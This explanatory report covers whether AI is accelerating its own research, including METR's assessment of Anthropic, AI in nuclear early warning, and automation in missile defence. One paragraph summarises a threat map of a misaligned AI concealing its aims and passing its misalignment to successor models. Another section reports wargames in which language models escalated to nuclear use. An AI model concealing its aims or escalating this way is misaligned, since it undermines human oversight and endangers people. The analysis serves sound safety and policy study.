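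A simple model shows when the loop would speed up and when it would fade. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Each further improvement is harder to find, so let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Twice the efficiency then means twice as much research each month, and every doubling takes

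2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doublings come at a steady rate. Above 1, the pace of research grows faster than the amount of research needed for the next doubling, so the doublings come closer together. Below 1 they spread out. The table starts both cases with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if r = 1.5 | Time taken if r = 0.75 |
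|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 15.1 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 19 months |
| Fourth | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fifth | 4.8 months | 30.2 months |
| All five | 3.3 years | 8.4 years |

Software ends up 32 times as efficient in both cases. If the first case continued, the time per doubling would shrink towards zero and the formula would give infinite efficiency after just under five years. That can't happen, so some limit not included in the model would have to slow progress before then.

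The most obvious limit is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a thousand extra AI researchers with no extra chips would spend much of their time waiting. If doubling the AI workforce on the same chips raises research output by only 41% (an exponent of one half), the loop speeds up only if half of r is greater than 1. With r = 1.5, half of r is 0.75, so progress slows in the case that previously led to an explosion, and each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last.

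In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) develop richer models in which the outcome also depends on the product of such responses around the loop. They roughly calculated in September that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, but seemed to be getting stronger. They add that AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case, the feedback loop could run quickly inside a company while the systems the company sold improved much less.

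*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI research with how quickly that research gets harder, and calls the loop self-amplifying when the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1. A company could cross this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and a rise in speed would not show that it had crossed. For example, a tool that permanently made every researcher twice as fast would double the pace of research once, and the pace would then stay at that level.

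### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 (R&D means research and development). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes their summary that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the two years before.

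METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

The figure of 2 depends heavily on how one reads a fairly small set of scores. METR's main estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with scores for models it has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, reports how the result changed under other assumptions. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay re-plotted the published chart and found that a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed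 by a milder speed-up, also fitted it well.

| Basis of the estimate | Who made or reported it | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic, cited by Mowshowitz | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic, cited by Mowshowitz | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | METR | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other choices of method | METR, reported by Bot Mutiny | 1.1 to 2.9 |
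| With every developer's models included | METR, reported by Bot Mutiny | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper line | dprkay | 1.63 after the jump |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's own warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Naam says Anthropic spent part of this time catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Epoch's public index gives the doubters some support, since the best score across all companies has kept rising by about 14 points a year. But the index can't include unreleased models, and METR explained that its figure of 1.9 was higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR had included them.

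Readers can't settle this by checking the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

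METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it needs the company's permission to see anything and receives free use of its models. Anthropic had a reason to report rapid progress, which attracts investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also had a reason to report a speed-up below 2, because it had promised stricter measures once its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it published a document saying that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that level, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they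 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the research AI does

In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Staff who answered informal polls thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave those polls very little weight, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

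Large gains for individuals can still produce a modest gain for the company. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the work as a whole goes only 1.85 times as fast. Similarly, even if the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would therefore have to come largely from AI helping people with the rest, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up happened this way. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

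OpenAI's position looks similar. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

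METR has also tested directly whether AI agents can improve the training of AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the experiment, which was based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models this already very fast program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so they would have achieved around 4% with the same budget. Stronger models have come out since, and it is unusually hard to speed up a program that dozens of people have already improved. But research becomes this hard once the easy improvements have been made, and that is when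 the value of r matters most.

On this evidence, AI is already speeding up AI research by a meaningful amount, but nobody has shown that the speed-up sustains itself. People still choose the directions and make the decisive contributions, and independent estimates of the feedback are either below the threshold for a self-sustaining speed-up or inconclusive. The evidence is changing quickly, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues predates METR's findings at Anthropic.

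Those findings alarmed many people who already worried about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". This forecast is naive because it extends a short, uncertain trend and assumes that no bottleneck appears. Most people who fear an AI takeover still expect extreme risks to be a few years away. A sceptic in the same article thought the METR report was "missing too much" to support strong conclusions, and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

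Faster research could weaken human control even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes ways a misaligned system that helps build its successors might pass its misalignment on to them. It does not estimate how likely these are, and it assumes the system conceals its aims. Faster research could also leave too little time for checking, even if no system conceals its aims. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July models in November, nearly four months after the date they referred to. If progress were twice as fast as before, a delay that long would cover more than seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

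## AI in the warning of nuclear attack

Officers at a nuclear warning centre have a few minutes to judge whether missiles are on their way, whereas METR needed 11 weeks to assess how fast one company was improving its models. The officers already rely on computers to process the sensor data, so the practical questions are how much more of the work AI should do and whether people would still notice its mistakes.

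### From launch to order

Early warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. American NC3 has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer published by IST (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

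Governments keep the exact timings secret, so the table gives rough estimates for an attack on the United States by missiles from Russian silos. The missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | Infrared sensors pick up the heat of the rocket engines | about 1 |
| First assessment | Officers check that the sensors are working and report how confident they are | 2 to 5 |
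| Conference | Commanders brief the president over a secure line and set out the options | from about 5 |
| Radar confirmation | Ground radars track the missiles and show where they are heading | about 10 to 15 |
| Decision | The president orders a response or waits | before about 20 to 25 |
| Order | Crews verify a coded message and launch missiles from their silos | a few minutes after the decision |

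A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less, leaving less time for every stage of the response. *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, Digi24's Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs essay by Erin Dumbacher, reports that American and Russian forces are both ready to launch once they detect enemy missiles in the air, and that American law does not require the president to consult anyone. The president would have only minutes to launch the missiles in silos before they were hit, but could still retaliate hours later because submarines at sea would survive the attack.

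Warning, advice and launch are separate functions. Warning establishes whether an attack is under way, advice sets out what leaders could do about it, and launch carries out an authenticated order. American doctrine divides the work further. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, lists five functions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them from day to day. An AI model that misreads a radar signal cannot send a launch order, but its mistake can mislead the people who can.

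### Where AI is used, planned or ruled out

In the United States, highly automated systems already process the infrared and radar data used to warn of nuclear attack, writes Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The same report summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, who noted that AI was already part of some components of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Five months earlier, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Shanahan and the specialists may have meant different things, since "AI" can refer to anything from an image classifier to a chatbot, and NC3 includes maintenance as well as warning.

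The American military wants more AI in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Saltini and colleagues report that in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, called AI "central" to modernising NC3. He wanted it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions, with people keeping the final authority over nuclear use. Progress may be slower than this suggests. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reports that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though one exception was protecting NC3 against hacking.

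The boundary is hardest to draw when AI gives advice. An American president has a printed handbook of nuclear options, often called the Black Book. Long imagines putting it on a tablet, then linking it to databases, then letting the software suggest information the president has not asked for, and finally letting it recommend a course of action. Each step is small and may be reasonable, but Long thinks each probably adds risk because researchers know little about how advanced AI affects human judgement.

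Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, is the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built it to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia inherited it. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Long writes that once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian report on work by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, describes it as passing launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. If so, a person still had to act. Perimeter followed fixed rules and predates modern AI. There is little public evidence about how Russia uses AI in warning today.

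Long attributes Perimeter to Soviet politics, because the leadership had no clear line of succession and did not trust its officers enough to delegate the decision to launch to them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former American officials, similarly claims that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

China is still building its warning system. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites reports that China is developing warning satellites and long-range radars, and that a nuclear order would probably go straight from the top military commission to the launch units. AI could help to sift data from the new satellites and radars, but official documents give few details. Chinese scholars disagree about whether AI should be used this way. One argued in 2022 that it would make warning more reliable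 and reduce misjudgement, while others worry that nobody could explain such a system's conclusions in an emergency.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

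On 3 June 1980 the displays showed two missiles, then 200, then other inconsistent numbers, and bomber crews started their engines. Again the sensors showed no missiles. The warning centre regularly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty chip worth less than a dollar had been turning some of the zeros into twos. The same fault caused a second alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the signals. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, another summary of Dumbacher's essay, credits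 Petrov's judgement alone with preventing a possible Soviet counterattack. That is probably too strong. His report meant that Soviet leaders never had to decide whether to retaliate, but if he had reported an attack, a counterattack would still have needed their decision, and Soviet radars would have found no missiles several minutes later.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on, and ended when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to ordering a launch.

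An automated system's response in these cases would have depended on what it checked. In 1979, a program that relied on the warning computer would have reported an attack, while one that compared the warning with the raw sensor data would have rejected it. In 1980, a routine check for transmission errors would have caught the fault. In 1995, the radar had detected a real rocket, and software with access to the Norwegian notice could have identified it immediately.

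Petrov's case is the hardest for automation, because the satellite system's software had rated the alarm as highly reliable. A rule to wait for radar confirmation would have stopped the false alarm. An AI model trained only on satellite images probably would not have, unless its training data included the same rare pattern of sunlight. A modern language model could easily produce Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but that argument could be wrong, since an enemy might start with a small strike on command centres.

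Every alarm so far has been false, so anyone who always disbelieved the warning would have a perfect record. These cases therefore don't show that people are generally better judges than machines, and nobody knows how well either would recognise a real attack.

### How much one alarm tells us

False alarms are so much more common than nuclear attacks that even a very good sensor will usually be wrong when it reports one. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. In a hundred million hours we would expect 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be real, or about 1%. In general,

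P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and f is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack.

If a second sensor of the same quality made errors independently of the first, it would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms but repeat only one of the 10,000 false ones. When both sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real would therefore be about 99%. This is a good reason to combine satellites with radars, because sunlit clouds that resemble a rocket engine in infrared don't resemble a missile on radar.

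If one AI model processes both feeds, it may get both wrong at the same time. It might have learned the same mistaken pattern for both, or one wrong intelligence report might affect how it interprets both. The next table shows how quickly the second check loses its value.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
|---|---|
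| 0.01% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Using two AI models would not necessarily solve this, because models that learned from the same data can make the same mistakes. Two screens that agree are persuasive, but the officer may not know how much of the agreement comes from shared software.

The arithmetic also depends on the starting probability, which nobody can measure. If a crisis raises it to one in a thousand per hour, a single alarm from the same sensor implies a 91% chance of attack. An officer could therefore reasonably dismiss a signal on a quiet day and take the same signal very seriously a week later if a crisis had begun. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

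### Whether AI could reduce false alarms and gain time

Long thinks AI could improve warning by quickly comparing new sensor data with records of earlier missile launches and by adding intelligence about whether an adversary's forces are on alert. He accepts that AI might raise a false alarm but thinks the added risk is probably modest, since the warning system is already partly automatic. Saltini and colleagues expect AI that combines several sensors to reduce false alarms and help distinguish warheads from decoys.

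In the example above, reducing false alarms from one hour in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 1% to 9%. This would be useful and would put less strain on the people on duty, but a second independent sensor would bring a much larger gain. AI would help most if it improved each check separately, and it could do harm if it merged them.

Long's proposal to add intelligence about the enemy's readiness has a similar weakness. This intelligence should affect the starting probability of an attack. But if a false report of an alert also makes the model more likely to read an ambiguous signal as a missile, the same mistake is counted twice.

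Records of past launches include many tests and space missions but no nuclear attack on a country with modern warning systems. A model could therefore be excellent at recognising ordinary launches but unreliable at recognising a real attack. An enemy might also design an attack to look harmless, or feed the system false signals. The specialists at the Federation's meeting wanted tests for false alarms and deliberate manipulation, and tests of officers and software working together. Officers may trust the software's output too readily (see "AI in missile defence").

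If software cut the first assessment from three minutes to 30 seconds, the president would have two and a half more minutes to think. But commanders could instead come to expect an earlier decision. One speaker at the meeting argued that slowness can calm a crisis because it leaves room for phone calls and second thoughts. So the benefit depends on a rule about how people use the time saved, which better software can't provide.

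Some false information would bypass the warning system. Dumbacher fears that a deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording, could persuade a leader that an enemy was about to strike. Better radar analysis would not prevent this, though a clear radar picture might help advisers argue against the false claim.

### Predicting a launch before it happens

Warning normally starts when a missile is launched, but military planners also want to know earlier. They use the term "left of launch" for attempts to stop a missile before it flies, by hacking, sabotage or bombing. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy. The magazine reported in June 2026 that the US military was increasingly using AI in systems that predict launches and identify targets it could attack to prevent them.

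Predicting a launch is much less certain than detecting one, because a satellite can measure the heat of a launch but not the intention to launch. Trucks leaving a missile base could mean an attack, an exercise or an attempt to hide the missiles from an attack. Suppose one suspicious movement in a thousand precedes an attack, and a model correctly predicts 99% of attacks but also wrongly predicts one after 1% of the other movements. Its predictions of attack would be right only about 9% of the time. It would also be hard to establish that a model was this accurate, because no country has launched a nuclear missile at another.

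Striking another country's launchers because of a predicted attack could start the war the strike was meant to prevent. Unlike a false alarm, which people can drop when no missiles arrive, a strike can't be undone. The attacker might also never learn that the prediction was wrong, since the destroyed missiles couldn't be launched whether or not an attack had been planned.

China has particular reason to worry, because its arsenal is smaller. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, describes more than 100 Chinese studies of the subject. Many of the researchers fear that American AI could find and destroy China's missiles before China could retaliate, and that it could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The shorter figure is the researchers' fear rather than a measured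 capability. But a government that believed the figure might decide to launch on warning, before its officers had properly checked the alarm.

Shanahan argues that the fear of AI that tracks submarines and mobile launchers can do harm even if the technology doesn't work. These are the weapons a country most relies on to survive a first strike. If it thinks the other side can find them, it has a stronger reason to use them early in a crisis.

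### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, all now long out of date, play the leaders of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. These results are relevant mainly to whether such models should give advice.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran a more detailed version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

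In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took nuclear action, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In open-ended scenarios, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. In scenarios with a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games. A test without deadlines would have made the model look safe, but a real nuclear warning always comes with a deadline.

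All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these two cases as choices, but his main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions. These were a nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other, both already close to all-out war.

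The rules of the game probably explain part of the escalation, since they may have made using nuclear weapons a good strategy. A side gained territory by escalating further than its rival, and won the game by gaining enough. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so one side could destroy the other and win. The models also received descriptions of their characters, one of whom was an unpredictable leader with a taste for dramatic gestures.

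The rules can't explain everything, because the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one open-ended scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns. Payne also had each model play both countries, and its style stayed much the same. But no people played these games, so they can't show that people would have been more careful. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared older models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

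Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that newer models may behave differently. He adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real war room, but good evidence that its advice could change sharply with a deadline or a few words in its instructions.

### Pledges to keep people in charge

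In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never before agreed to this publicly with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step. The statement is not binding and does not define human control. A president who reads a full briefing and questions the officers exercises control, but one who presses "approve" on a single recommendation with 90 seconds left also does so on paper.

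Little has followed from it. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian account of the same New York Times investigation, reports that the two governments held no official talks on the subject afterwards. Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear risks at a recent summit in Shenzhen but did not mention AI in nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that a Chinese policy paper from November 2025 returned to an older, vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapons systems".

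American policy has gone further on paper. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise from launch to at least some of the warning and advice. But the promise doesn't specify which actions are critical, or how much a person must check. Saalman adds that the Trump administration published no nuclear review in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether the policy still holds.

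In the defence act for the 2025 financial year, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy has no penalty attached and mainly protects this last step, so AI could shape everything the president sees without breaching it.

International texts are weaker still. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised human control of nuclear weapons in a UN working paper that does not mention AI. A draft American declaration on military AI included a similar promise, but Shanahan points out that it was missing from the published version. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI.

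Other countries would also struggle to verify these promises. Governments guard their nuclear command systems closely, and they can change software overnight without leaving any sign a satellite could photograph. Some governments might even want rivals to think they had automated a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz described an imaginary Russian attack on Estonia to more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons against NATO if it intervened. In one version people controlled the threat, and in the other a machine would carry it out automatically. Fakti.bg reports that the automated threat made the public over 13% more likely to believe Russia would act, and made the politicians about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence.

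The effect was moderate, and most people did not change their position. Still, it shows that automation could have some value as a threat, even if the government was bluffing. A pledge would remove that value only if rivals believed it.

Existing promises are clearest about the decision to launch, which no government is known to have handed to AI. According to Al Bayan, Philip Reiner, who heads IST and co-wrote its primer, told the New York Times that AI systems increasingly shape the information and analysis behind that decision. A person could therefore keep sole authority to launch but have no independent way to check a warning of attack. Whether an AI could cause a launch by itself depends on what it could access and whom it could deceive (see "What a takeover would require, and how control could be lost without one").

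## AI in missile defence

No government has publicly given AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but some defensive weapons have been able to fire without a person's approval since the 1980s. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper, lists several that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, including Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, and two air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. In their classic form, these systems follow rules that engineers wrote, so their record is better evidence of how people work with fast machines than of how modern AI would behave.

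### How an interception works

An interception has six steps. Satellites or radars detect the missile, and software combines repeated measurements into a track and predicts the missile's path. The defenders must then tell warheads from decoys. This is hardest in space, where a light balloon moves as fast as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. Next, software assigns interceptors to targets, and the interceptors fly to the predicted meeting points, correcting their course as they go. Finally, the defenders use sensors to assess whether each target was hit, so that they can fire again if there is time.

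Computers do almost all the tracking and calculation, which no person could do fast enough. People mainly decide what an object is and whether to fire at it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that Patriot and Aegis divide the work between computers and people in nearly the same way (*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

| Setting | What the system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
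| Manual identification | Tracks the object | Labels it friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Labels the object from its position, speed and radio signals | Decides whether to engage it |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out and ranks the threats | Gives the command to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at anything that meets set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

In the last setting, the operator has only a veto, which is useless unless they notice a mistake within seconds. Aegis also has a setting that removes objects from the display if they match the criteria for false tracks, such as those caused by bad weather, so the operator can't see them to question the decision.

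Israel's Iron Dome defends against short-range rockets. It predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Public accounts describe soldiers who approve or cancel interceptions within seconds, but differ on whether the system can fire by itself.

Modern AI could help most with telling warheads from decoys. In *Pentagon Says Golden Dome -- "Generational Investment" -- Takes Flight*, the defence journalist Osborn expects AI to compare sensor readings with a large database and recommend a weapon for each target, but this is not an official plan. The database would have the least data on an enemy's best decoys, because the enemy would try to keep them secret until a war.

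### Which interceptor takes which warhead

Engineers call the fourth step the weapon–target assignment problem. The aim is to minimise the expected value of what gets through:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the value of what warhead i would destroy, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor j would stop it. xᵢⱼ is 1 if we assign interceptor j to warhead i and 0 otherwise. Each interceptor can go to only one warhead. The product Π is the chance that every interceptor assigned to a warhead misses, and the sum Σ is the total expected loss.

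Suppose one warhead is heading for a city worth 10 and another for an airfield worth 1, and the defenders have two interceptors that each work 80% of the time. If they fire one interceptor at each warhead, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. If they fire both at the city's warhead, the expected loss is 0.04 × 10 + 1 = 1.4, so the best plan leaves the airfield undefended. Software can do this calculation, but somebody has to choose the values. That is a political decision, and people have time to make it before a war.

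The next table shows a larger attack, with 100 equally important warheads and the same 80% success rate.

| Plan | Interceptors used | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One shot at each warhead | 100 | 20 |
| Two independent shots at each | 200 | 4 |
| One shot at each, then a second at the survivors | 120 | 4 |
| Two shots at each, but both always hit or miss together | 200 | 20 |
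| One shot at each of 100 warheads and 100 identical decoys | 200 | 20 |

Even with two independent shots at each warhead, the chance of stopping all 100 is less than 2%. The assumed success rate is also higher than that of the American system against long-range missiles, which has hit its target in a little over half of about 20 tests. At 55% per shot, two shots at each warhead would let about 20 of the 100 through.

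Waiting to see the result of the first shot before firing again saves 80 interceptors, but only if there is enough time. A pause for human approval could use up that time. People would also struggle to check the software's plan. Ten interceptors can be assigned to ten warheads in ten billion ways, and no known method quickly finds the best assignment in every large case, so practical programs produce a good one that may not be the best.

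### Why interceptors in space leave so little time

A long-range missile is easiest to find while its engines are burning, because it is very hot and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. This phase lasts about three minutes for a typical solid-fuel missile and somewhat longer for a liquid-fuel one. Defenders usually can't place ground-based interceptors close enough to reach a missile deep inside Russia or China in that time, so the United States wants to put interceptors in orbit.

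If a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and sensors need 60 seconds to detect and track it, 120 seconds remain to intercept it before they burn out. An interceptor that averages 4 kilometres a second could reach a missile 480 kilometres away in that time. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor's reach falls to 360 kilometres and it covers only 56% of the original area. The defenders would need nearly 1.8 times as many interceptors in orbit to make up for this. This rough estimate ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate.

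A person cannot approve each shot in a large attack. If 100 missiles are launched at once and each requires two interceptors, a person with 30 seconds would have 0.15 seconds to approve each shot. That person could instead authorise the defence against the whole attack once and leave the individual shots to software. This preserves some human control, provided that the attack is real and the software can recognise it.

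Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, wants an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. In the example above, removing the 30-second approval adds 120 kilometres of reach, while cutting the software's response from one second to a millisecond adds only about 4. Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing the person, and the software could take an extra second for checks with little loss of reach.

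### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot made only 11 launches, so two of the 11 hit allied aircraft.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official review that counted nine ballistic missile attacks Patriot might have countered in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If a system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The same problem is more severe in nuclear warning, where it makes most alarms false.

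The Army had also taught its Patriot crews to trust the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and that training consisted largely of rote drills. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with such systems for 35 years, concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

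After the Tornado was lost, the Army brought in measures to put people firmly in control, but Patriot still shot down the F-18. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, a commander who meant only to prepare for a launch ordered the launchers made ready while the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired.

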